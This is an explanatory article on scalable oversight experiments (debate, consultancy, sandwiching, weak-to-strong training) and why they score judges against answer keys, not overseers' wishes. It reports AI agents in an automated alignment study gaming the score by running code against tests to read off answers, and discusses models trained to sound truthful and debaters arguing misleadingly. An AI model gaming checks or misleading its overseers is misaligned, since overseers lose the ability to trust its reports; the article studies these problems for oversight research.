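# Why AI oversight experiments test factual questions rather than what overseers want

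## How an oversight experiment works

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise an AI system that has more knowledge than they do or performs better at the task. In most scalable oversight experiments, a judge who lacks some knowledge or skill tries to answer a question with help from a system that has it. The experimenter already knows the right answer and counts how often the judge reaches it.

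Oversight experiments are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses, and training makes the model produce more responses like the highly rated ones. This works when raters can tell good responses from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe a case where they could not. A system produces a million lines of very complicated code, and nobody can reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the system answers questions about it honestly. People could still rate the code, and training would still use their ratings. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models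 to sound truthful whether or not they are.

Ordinary limits can put a person in this position. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists missing knowledge (deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law), limited capacity (nobody can work through every option for a city's transit system) and bias, especially in quick answers. This can happen without the system deceiving anyone on purpose, because a system trained on human answers may have learned no standard of truth apart from what people say is best.

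*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranges tasks by how much people can do unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a system can learn by copying them. They can't do other tasks themselves but can recognise a good performance; the usual example is a robot's backflip. In still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to find, even with an explanation. Oversight protocols are meant for these tasks. An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge evaluates a stronger system, intended to produce verdicts accurate enough to train that system on. The overseer is the person, or the model standing in for a person, whose judgement is used to evaluate or train the system. In an experiment, the judge is whoever fills the overseer's role by giving the verdict on an answer.

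### The four parts

An oversight experiment needs a question with an answer key, a gap between judge and system, a protocol, and a score.

The answer key is the experimenter's record of correct answers, which the judge does not see. Many questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues used its harder questions about science-fiction stories. Most readers given only 45 seconds with the story got these wrong, and all readers without a time limit got them right, so the questions are hard but have agreed answers. The experimenters then cut the options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, built two-option questions from nine datasets covering mathematics, logic and science as well as reading.

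The experimenter can create the gap by hiding the story from the judge. General knowledge helps little with fiction. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Kenton and colleagues considered this handicap artificial, since a superhuman system would presumably also reason better than its overseers. So on some tasks they gave the judge and debaters the same material but used a weaker model as the judge. For example, GPT-3.5 judged arguments by Gemini Pro 1.5.

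The protocol specifies who argues for what, in what order and at what length, and whether the judge may ask questions. The protocols researchers compare most often are debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it.

### One question, two protocols

In one invented story, a letter disappears from a ship captain's desk. A judge who hasn't read the story must answer the question "Who stole the letter in this story?" by choosing between the cook and the captain's nephew. The answer key lists the nephew. Early in the story, a steward sees the cook leave the cabin with something white under his apron, but many pages later it turns out to have been a tablecloth. At dinner, the nephew repeats a phrase from the letter, which the captain has shown to nobody.

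In a debate, the experimenter assigns one system to each answer and gives both the story. They write their opening statements simultaneously. The system arguing for the cook quotes the steward's sighting. Software checks the quotation against the text and marks it as genuine, so the judge can trust the quoted words but nothing else that either debater writes. The system arguing for the nephew quotes the dinner scene, and in the next round it adds the passage about the tablecloth. Its opponent suggests that the nephew could have heard the phrase from his uncle. The nephew's side replies by quoting the captain, who said he had shown the letter to nobody. The judge picks an answer after a set number of rounds. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three.

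Limits on quotation are important because without them the debaters could paste in the whole text, and the judge would have the same information they do. Michael and colleagues let each debater quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

The hope that debate will work rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the ship story, the case for the cook uses a real quotation misleadingly, and one more quotation refutes it. The example is designed to favour debate, and whether misleading arguments are usually this easy to refute in practice is an empirical question.

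A consultancy uses the same question but only one system, the consultant. The experimenter assigns it the cook or the nephew with equal probability, and the judge does not know which answer is correct. Suppose the consultant has to argue for the cook. It quotes the steward's sighting, and no opponent brings up the tablecloth. The judge can ask what was under the apron, but a persuasive consultant will answer with some other passage that makes the cook look bad. A good enough question might still expose the weakness in the case, but the judge has to think of it alone.

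Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person hears from only one expert, who may be misleading them. They doubled the consultant's text allowance so that a round of consultancy contains as much argument as a round of debate. They also gave the consultant an even chance of arguing for the right answer, though an ordinary assistant might well be right more than half the time.

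### Judge accuracy

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the answer key. For debate that is a plain count. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues run each question both ways and take the average:

judge accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer + accuracy when it argues for the wrong one)

Averaging the two scores keeps a judge who is too trusting from looking good. A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% when the consultant argues for the right answer and 0% when the consultant argues for the wrong one. That averages to 50%, the same as flipping a coin. A judge who scores 95% and 55% averages 75%.

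Interpreting an accuracy figure also requires reference points. Khan and colleagues report the accuracy of a naive judge, who sees only the question and the two options, and an expert judge, who has the full text. A useful protocol raises the judge's accuracy well above the naive judge's and towards the expert's. In their study, human judges reached 88% with debate, compared with 60% for naive judges.

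Some experiments also score judges' confidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges gave probabilities and scored log₂(p) − 0.05t for each debate, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who asks for two more rounds and ends at 90% for the nephew, the correct answer, scores about −0.25, while one who asks for the same number and ends at 90% for the cook scores about −3.42. The formula rewards judges for reporting what they believe and for stopping once they are unlikely to learn much from another round.

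The same method has been used on questions that divide the public. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them assess claims about the disease after a debate or a consultancy. Whatever the judges' views, the score still measured how well their verdicts matched the facts.

### Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training

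In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise a model, and the experimenter scores them against experts or an answer key. The name comes from the model's ability lying between that of the two groups. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) takes the design from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, along with her example, in which laypeople try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has absorbed a great deal of both valid and debunked medical research. They can't consult clinicians or the medical literature, and clinicians assess the result only at the end. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with labels from existing datasets. Participants chatted with an AI assistant to answer either specialised exam questions or QuALITY questions about a story, with five minutes for a story that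 takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Using labels made the experiment much easier to run, but it also narrowed the subjects it could cover, because a multiple-choice label only shows whether a participant picked the right option and can't be used to assess a page of advice as a clinician would.

Weak-to-strong training means training a stronger model on labels produced by a weaker one, with no conversation or arguments to weigh. Burns and colleagues first trained a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples, making some mistakes. They then trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they separately trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. A model trained on the teacher's labels might copy the teacher's mistakes, or it might do better than the teacher if it already has the relevant knowledge and the labels only have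 to draw it out. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model trained on correct labels that training on the teacher's labels closes. Burns and colleagues applied the method to language tasks, chess puzzles with known solutions, and records of which chatbot responses people preferred.

### A question and a request

"Who stole the letter in this story?" is a factual question because its correct answer does not depend on what the overseer wants. If the nephew stole it, the experimenter can write "the nephew" in the answer key before recruiting any judges, and a judge is wrong to name the cook because they like the nephew.

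"Shorten this report for me" is different because a good result depends on who is asking and why. A finance director may need one page for a board meeting, while a researcher may need to get under a journal's word limit without losing a table. The experimenter can't write an answer key without knowing who made the request and what they need it for. Some faults, such as turning a loss into a profit, would still be wrong in any version.

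Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with a question that mixes fact and preference, "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and they argue over whether a passport can arrive in time for Bali, which is a matter of fact. Whether heat is worse than cold depends on the traveller, who is also the judge in this illustration. The judge of a reading-comprehension debate has no personal stake in the story and only wants the right answer.

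Even when it is clear who is asking, "what the overseer wants" can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. For a request like the finance director's, three senses matter most.

One standard for judging a system is the literal wording of its instructions. By this standard, a system told to shorten a report succeeds if it deletes the last ten pages. Gabriel illustrates the trouble with such literalism using King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and an AI agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race.

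The intention behind the wording of a particular request is what the person wants done, including what they left unsaid. The director wants the findings and the cost table kept and the background cut. She did not mention the table because keeping it seemed obvious.

Her considered preference is what she would want after learning more and thinking longer. Suppose she doesn't know that several board members plan to attack the report's methods. If she had known, she would have kept the methods section, and she might have decided against shortening the report at all. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an idealised version, which is the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, and the paper concedes that it may not be well defined for real people.

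These senses can conflict. Cutting the methods section carries out the director's intention but goes against her considered preference. Keeping it does the opposite, and it is far from obvious that an assistant should overrule her based on what she would think if she knew more. Telling her about the board members would be better than either, but a score based only on the finished document wouldn't reward that.

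A system can also try to do what a person wants and fail. The essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* counts a system as aligned if it is trying to do what a person wants, even if it sets out to buy apples that the person turns out not to want. By that definition, a bad summary may come from an aligned system that misunderstood the director, and the summary alone isn't enough to tell whether that happened.

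Training data makes the senses even harder to tell apart. Developers rely heavily on people's choices, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that the preferences behind a choice may be underspecified or misinformed. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. If the director rates a summary highly, she may be approving its length, its fit with her plans, or a choice she would regret after the meeting.

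An experiment therefore has to keep the three senses apart to show how well an AI serves its overseer. A word counter can check whether a response follows the wording. An experimenter can score the intention only by asking the director, or by inventing a director and deciding what she intends. Her considered preference is harder to determine, because she has not yet done the learning and thinking that would produce it.

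## Why experimenters choose questions with known answers

Researchers hope to use debate on questions they have no other way of answering. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell point out that this makes debate hard to test, because researchers have nothing to check the judge's verdict against. If they had another source of truth for a question, they would train a model on that source directly and wouldn't need the debate.

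Irving and Askell get around this by starting with simple questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not, which puts the judge in roughly the position of a future overseer.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike described the same difficulty in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He described oversight as sorting answers into good and bad without the correct labels, and asked how anyone would know they were making progress. Researchers have usually found labels by testing the answer, such as by running code, or by paying people who know more than the judges. Leike expects both methods to eventually fail, because nobody will know more than the system and some outcomes, such as an agent hurting someone, are too harmful to risk in a test.

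An experimenter can deliberately add a flaw to an answer of unknown quality, so that the altered version is very probably worse than the original. At OpenAI, people added bugs to ChatGPT's answers to coding tasks and recorded what they had added. This record gave the experimenters an answer key, even though they didn't know how good the original code was. When the answer responds to a request, this method works only if the change would make the answer worse for anyone. Halving a revenue figure in a summary makes it worse for every reader, but cutting the methods section makes it worse for some and better for others.

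### What makes a question usable

Irving and Askell list nine properties they want in a debate task, the last two optional or ideal. The table compares a question about the stolen letter with the finance director's request for a shorter report.

| Property | "Who stole the letter in this story?" | "Shorten this report for me" |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter knows the true answer | Yes, from the story | Only after finding out what the director wants |
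| False answers are plausible | Yes, the cook looks guilty | Several different summaries may all be good |
| Debaters know more than the judge | Yes, if the experimenter hides the story | About the report, perhaps; about what she wants, no |
| A full proof is too long for the debate | Yes, with limits on quotation | Unclear what would count as a proof |
| The judge can check some facts | Yes, verified quotations | Yes for figures, and she can consult her own wishes |
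| Nothing in the delivery gives a liar away | Written arguments help | Written arguments help |
| There are enough questions, judges and debaters | Existing datasets supply the questions | Each request needs the person who made it |
| The task tests a known bias (optional) | Possible with the right topic | Possible, but bias is hard to tell from taste |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | Not very | Yes |

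The request's main strength is its realism, which Irving and Askell treat as desirable but not essential, and it is weakest on the properties that make scoring possible. They also describe a debate that would be useless because the judge would have nothing to check: both debaters saw a coin toss and the judge did not. A debate about what the director had in mind is closer to the reverse, because she knows the answer and the debaters don't.

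Some of these properties conflict even for factual questions. An easy question is more likely to have a known answer but less likely to have a plausible false one. Artificial games have most of the properties at once. In a prototype that Irving and Askell describe, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and one pixel that each could reveal at the end. Photographs are plentiful and the right answer is obvious to the debaters, but nobody needs to oversee an AI system at this task. The honest player usually won in informal play, but Irving and Askell were wary of reading much into that because a judge could catch a human liar just by making both players list details quickly.

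They also tried debates between experts. In one about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was there for the whole debate believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about what the question meant. In the next debate, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone judging it identified the honest debater. Without knowing who was lying, the organisers could not have seen that the first debate had failed. If the debaters had been arguing over which of two summaries the layperson wanted, the organisers could have taken the same misunderstanding for a preference.

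### How the scores depend on a key

Experimenters measure a judge's accuracy by counting the verdicts that match an answer key. They also need the key before the judge gives a verdict, because they can't assign a debater or consultant to argue for the wrong answer without knowing which answer is wrong.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) dropped assigned sides, so no model has to defend an answer it would reject. One model proposes its own solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic decides whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The experimenters still needed test cases for the programs and hidden solutions for the puzzles, because their score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

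Even with a perfect answer key, accuracy can be misleading. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a protocol in which an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose answers to a sample of school mathematics problems, it was right more than 90% of the time, so the judge would have scored just as high without overseeing anything.

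They propose measuring how much better a system does by arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference (ASD) is

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

Here p⊤ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after a system argues for it, and p⊥ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after a system argues for that one. If the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero and the system gains nothing by being truthful. A negative value would mean that the system does better by lying. In a debate where identical debaters write simultaneously, swapping the sides leaves the judge with the same transcript, so the ASD becomes another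 measure of the judge's accuracy.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small trial, which they present as a demonstration, on 100 problems with GPT-4o mini as judge. They used a variant of their measure that avoids infinite values. It reduces to 2(p⊤ − p⊥), so it runs from −2 to 2. Debate averaged about 1.4, a judge who heard no arguments about 1.2, and consultancy about 0.3. This suggests that this judge was better off ignoring a lone adviser than questioning one.

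To compute either version, the experimenter must know which run was truthful. The researchers had the correct answer to every problem and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a plausible wrong one. They suggest that the method could extend to tasks where each possible answer has a value, such as a quality rating, instead of a true or false label. For the director's report, someone would have to give each draft a numerical score, and the ASD would only be as good as that person's knowledge of what the director wants.

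### When the judge's verdict is the key

The director is the authority on what she wants, but if her verdict settles which summary is right, judge accuracy is 100% for every protocol. The score then can't show that one protocol is better than another. Suppose two AI systems argue for different summaries and she picks the first. If the answer key records whatever she picked, her verdict matches it. It would also have matched if she had picked the second, tossed a coin, or believed a false claim about what the first summary left out.

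The ASD would also be much less useful if "true" meant whichever answer the judge found more convincing when a system argued for it. p⊤ could then never be smaller than p⊥, so the ASD could never be negative. It would still measure the difference in persuasiveness between the two arguments, but it could not be used to detect a protocol that rewards misleading the judge.

People who use language models as judges face a version of this problem. The benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) includes tasks with free-form output, which passes when a model agrees that it satisfies a written description. People supplied the labels for 15 of the benchmark's 54 directories. For the other 39, a model generated the labels and people calibrated them. The authors acknowledge that they spend most of the paper arguing against this arrangement.

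*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) describes a check that requires an answer key. Model judges rated answers from 1 to 5, including answers the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. Without seeing the correct answer, the judges gave right answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32. They separated the two far more clearly when they could see the correct answer, so the researchers used those ratings to set the ends of the scale. Judges of the director's summaries can't be checked this way until someone establishes which summaries are good.

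An experimenter can avoid checking a verdict against itself by collecting a second one, such as the director's verdict after the board meeting. The score then measures agreement between the two verdicts, and the experimenter needs a separate reason to think the later one is better.

### Cost, speed and sample size

Elasky and colleagues say they chose code and logic tasks "because correctness is most directly measurable" there. They describe these tasks as testbeds for the work that interests them in the long term, such as designing experiments and planning long projects. Few checkable tasks were suitable, since most of the benchmarks they surveyed were either too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. A mechanical check can also test for something other than what the task requires. When they ran debates on another coding benchmark, the transcripts revealed tests that did not match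 the written specifications.

Experimenters also need a lot of questions. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time under one protocol and 80% under another. If each protocol gets separate questions, an experimenter needs about 1,100 for each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Elasky and colleagues could run 976 programming problems because a computer marks the answers. An experimenter working with requests would need over a thousand per protocol, plus time from the people who made them.

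Human judges add noise even with a good answer key. Leike's talk describes an experiment on whether a model's criticisms helped people recognise faulty code. Test cases had already shown which code was faulty. People did better on average with the criticisms, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out chance.

An answer key matters even more when AI systems do the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looking for better methods of weak-to-strong training. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The technical account of the study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains that the agents could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they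 liked but could not see the correct labels. The models were small enough to train in less than two hours. Nobody could run a search like this if a person had to assess every attempt.

Anthropic chose the problem for that reason and says that most alignment problems are much less neat. The agents also tried to game the score. In a task where agents had to predict whether code was correct, one realised it could run the code against some tests and read off the answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. Even with an automatic answer key, people still had to check how the agents got their results.

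### Are hard-to-check facts the bottleneck?

Leaving requests out of experiments would matter less if understanding them were easier than checking facts. A capable model can usually guess that a finance director wants the findings and the main figures kept, and she can read the page and complain if it guessed wrong. She can't easily tell whether the cost forecast on that page rests on a faulty formula. If checking facts like these is what limits oversight, experiments can reasonably model her difficulty with a judge who hasn't read the story or can't solve the programming problem. Settling facts also reveals a good deal about what people want, because, as Irving and Askell observe, values are entangled with many facts about the world. One such fact is whether the board will attack the report's methods.

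Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) supports part of this. He reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, according to tests in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another assesses the result. He calls this alignment "on easy mode" because researchers can still read and understand what the models produce, and he thinks the hard problem starts when they can't. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger also judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned.

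This is weaker evidence about ordinary requests than it may seem, because Leike's examples of what the tests look for include deception and blackmail, which are wrong whoever the user is. A model that never blackmails anyone can still get an ordinary request wrong, for example by cutting the table that the director needed. The assessor is also a model, and Leike calls the measure very imperfect.

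The bottleneck argument assumes that if a model can work out what the director means, it will act on that. But a model trained on raters' approval could understand her fully and still learn to write pages that raters approve quickly.

It also assumes that she will notice when a model has misunderstood her. That is plausible for a one-page summary, but in a six-month project an AI system might make thousands of small choices that depend on what she would have wanted, and she would see few of them. Checking whether the system followed her intention would then be as hard for her as checking the formula behind the forecast, and an experiment with story questions would not have tested this.

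*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most oversight protocols also split a hard task into parts and rely on one person to judge each part clearly and correctly. Some parts may stay contentious. In the paper's example, experts could reasonably disagree about how relevant a particular experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but the paper treats how often that holds for alignment research as an open question. Leike's experience gives some reason for caution. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without crisp answers and, by his account, made little progress. His best guess was that the labeled tasks of this kind did not benefit from reasoning, so the team's techniques had little to improve.

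## What debate and consultancy experiments measured

The main experiments on debate and consultancy appeared between 2022 and 2026. The earlier ones mostly used judges who knew nothing about the subject and had no opinion on it. Later ones put judges in a position closer to that of a real overseer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that the model advising them was usually right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debate could correct people who started with false beliefs. All of these experiments scored judges against known answers.

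| Study | Task | Source of the key | Judge | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Exam questions; story questions with five minutes to read | Dataset labels | People chatting with a model | The model alone | People about 10 points better |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Questions about a hidden story | Question writers | People | Consultancy | Human debaters: 84% v 74%. AI debaters: 78% v 80% |
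| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Questions about a hidden story | Question writers | People; models | Consultancy | People: 88% v 78%. Models: 76% v 54% |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Nine datasets, three with a hidden article | Dataset labels | Models | Consultancy; the judge answering alone | Better than consultancy on all nine; clearly better than answering alone only with a hidden article |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025 | Claims about COVID-19 | Expert-checked labels | People with mainstream or sceptical views | Consultancy | 70.1% v 60.0% |
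| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Law, surgery and translation questions | Multiple-choice answers | People chatting with a model | The model alone | 69% v 75% |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Programming problems and logic puzzles | Test cases and hidden solutions | Models | Consultancy without assigned sides | Better on three of five model pairings |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claims about little-known technologies | Researchers' true and false statements | People | The same people before the debate | 57.6% v 41.3% |

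Percentages are judge accuracy, and they are only comparable within a row because the questions differ so much in difficulty.

### Chatting with the model

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants could ask an AI assistant anything they liked, and nobody argued against it. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone on both tasks, and up to 36 points higher than they had without help. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions, but the researchers excluded one person from each group for scoring too high without help (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others), so each result describes only four people. The exclusion was reasonable because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who know less than the model.

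Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and suggested that teams beat both of their members on the exam questions because participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This is a simpler explanation than that people were catching the model's mistakes. Suppose a person knows 40 answers out of 100, and the model is right 60% of the time both on those 40 and on the other 60. The person gets 40 + 36 = 76 right and beats the model by 16 points without judging whether any of its arguments are sound. This advantage shrinks as models improve, because there are fewer questions that the person can answer and the model can't.

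The transcripts fit this explanation. The conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. People may also send more messages about harder questions, so this is suggestive at best. There was no such pattern on the story questions, which makes sense because nobody could have known the stories beforehand.

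In a more controlled follow-up experiment, 192 people answered two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. People who first read the model's arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Reading both sides did help when the model was wrong.

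In a longer experiment, 106 freelancers had time to check GPT-4's answers online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its claims. These questions gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple protocols and that their results provide little evidence about multi-round debate.

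A protocol for supervising a mostly reliable AI system has to produce more accurate answers than simply believing the system. Standard consultancy can't test this, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and blind trust therefore scores only 50%. With a model that is right 75% of the time, blind trust scores 75%, so a protocol whose judges score 73% makes the final answers slightly worse than accepting whatever the model says.

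### When the judge cannot see the text

Debate has succeeded most clearly on questions about a text that the judge hasn't read. According to Michael and colleagues, the first attempts found no significant benefit. Judges in those experiments had 90 seconds to skim the story, and debaters could answer each other at most once. Michael and colleagues instead hid the story completely, let judges question the debaters, and let each debate run until the judge wanted to stop.

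Judges answered correctly in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. The debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for the consultancies, and revealed only about 3.5% of the story.

The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant, as in the ship story when nobody mentions the tablecloth. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. Michael and colleagues expect that problem to shrink as debaters get better, but they point out that dishonest debaters would get better too.

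When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges of its consultancies were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because its false arguments were easy to spot, while honest ones always left some doubt. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time.

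Khan and colleagues improved AI debaters' arguments by having a model write 16 versions of each one and keeping the version that another model rated most persuasive. With these debaters, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after debate and 78% after consultancy. Model judges answered 76% and 54% correctly. They scored 48% with no help and about 92% when they could read the story, so debate closed roughly 60% of that gap. The researchers were surprised that letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

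Model judges were less accurate when debaters could only argue, and more accurate when debaters could only present verified quotations, than when debaters could do both. So these judges learned more from the evidence than from the reasoning around it, and the reasoning sometimes misled them. Khan and colleagues restrict their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence, because a liar could otherwise invent "an alternative narrative in which their answer is correct". They also note that their stronger and weaker models differed only in what each could read.

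These results support using debate when a system has read something that its overseer hasn't and both can refer to the same record. For example, the finance director might use debate to find out what a 400-page contract says about late payment. The results are weaker evidence about cases where she can read the whole contract but still can't follow it.

### When the judge can see everything

If the judge has the same material as the debaters, a debate has to help the judge reason about that material. This has proved harder than helping a judge by revealing a missing passage.

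Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of task, with 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but they consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. A judge answering alone is a tougher baseline. On the three tasks with a hidden article, debate beat a judge who answered without the article, but not one who had read it. On mathematics, logic and the other tasks where the judge saw everything, results were mixed, and a judge weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate.

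Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges' training may partly explain the poor results. Developers train and test models on answering questions directly, and a model may have had very little practice at weighing one argument against another. If so, the same experiment might give better results with judges trained for the task, and it would be too early to conclude that debate can't help with reasoning.

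Elasky and colleagues looked for a more specific explanation in their debates between a proposer and a critic. The judge could read the whole problem and solution. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

Macro-F1 averages a judge's scores on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. One model in the experiments solved about 74% of the programming problems by itself. A judge that accepted every solution from that model would be about 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.42 because it would score zero on the incorrect solutions.

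| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

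Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was with only the problem and the solution. The judge also had to treat the critic's remarks as claims to check. For example, if a critic named an input that makes a program fail, the judge could work through the program with that input. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken. It tended to report only that the critic disagreed.

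Most of the benefit of debate came from judges rejecting more incorrect solutions. In the three successful pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. If the verdicts are used for training, accepting an incorrect solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning. Further rounds of argument after a single critique added no measurable benefit.

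Elasky and colleagues say that their condition doesn't carry over neatly to debates in which the experimenter assigns the sides, and they don't try to reconcile all the earlier findings. They don't use the condition to explain the hidden-story results, although it appears to fit them, because a debater who has read the story knows more than a judge who hasn't, and a verified quotation needs no further checking.

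They also caution that their own finding rests on only five pairings, and that the three that gained were also the most capable, so general ability might explain some of the pattern. They call the idea that debate would work the same way where no program can check the answer "a hypothesis warranting further work, not a finding from our experiments". They suggest that developers could check in advance whether a critic beats the judge, but that check also needs an answer key.

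Carro and colleagues also got mixed results with model judges. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about technology and hid no text from the judges, which were other models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both judges had answered most questions correctly before the debates, so the debates had few errors to correct but could still introduce new ones.

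### Judges who already have an opinion

Real overseers often have views about the subject in question, unlike people judging a debate about a science-fiction story they haven't read. Two studies tested whether debate still works when the judge has such views.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed whether claims were true or false, and experts had checked the correct answers against journal articles. The debaters and the consultant were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

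Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. The difference between the protocols was about 15 points for judges with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

Consultancy did the most damage when judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. In those sessions, judges with mainstream views kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Consultancy also left judges overconfident. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

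The study is weaker evidence about stubborn false beliefs than its design might suggest. Before the debates, the sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and the judges with mainstream views 64.2%, so their general views made hardly any difference to how well they assessed particular claims. In the paper's example, someone who believes that masks work may still be unsure whether a homemade cloth mask is worse than a surgical one.

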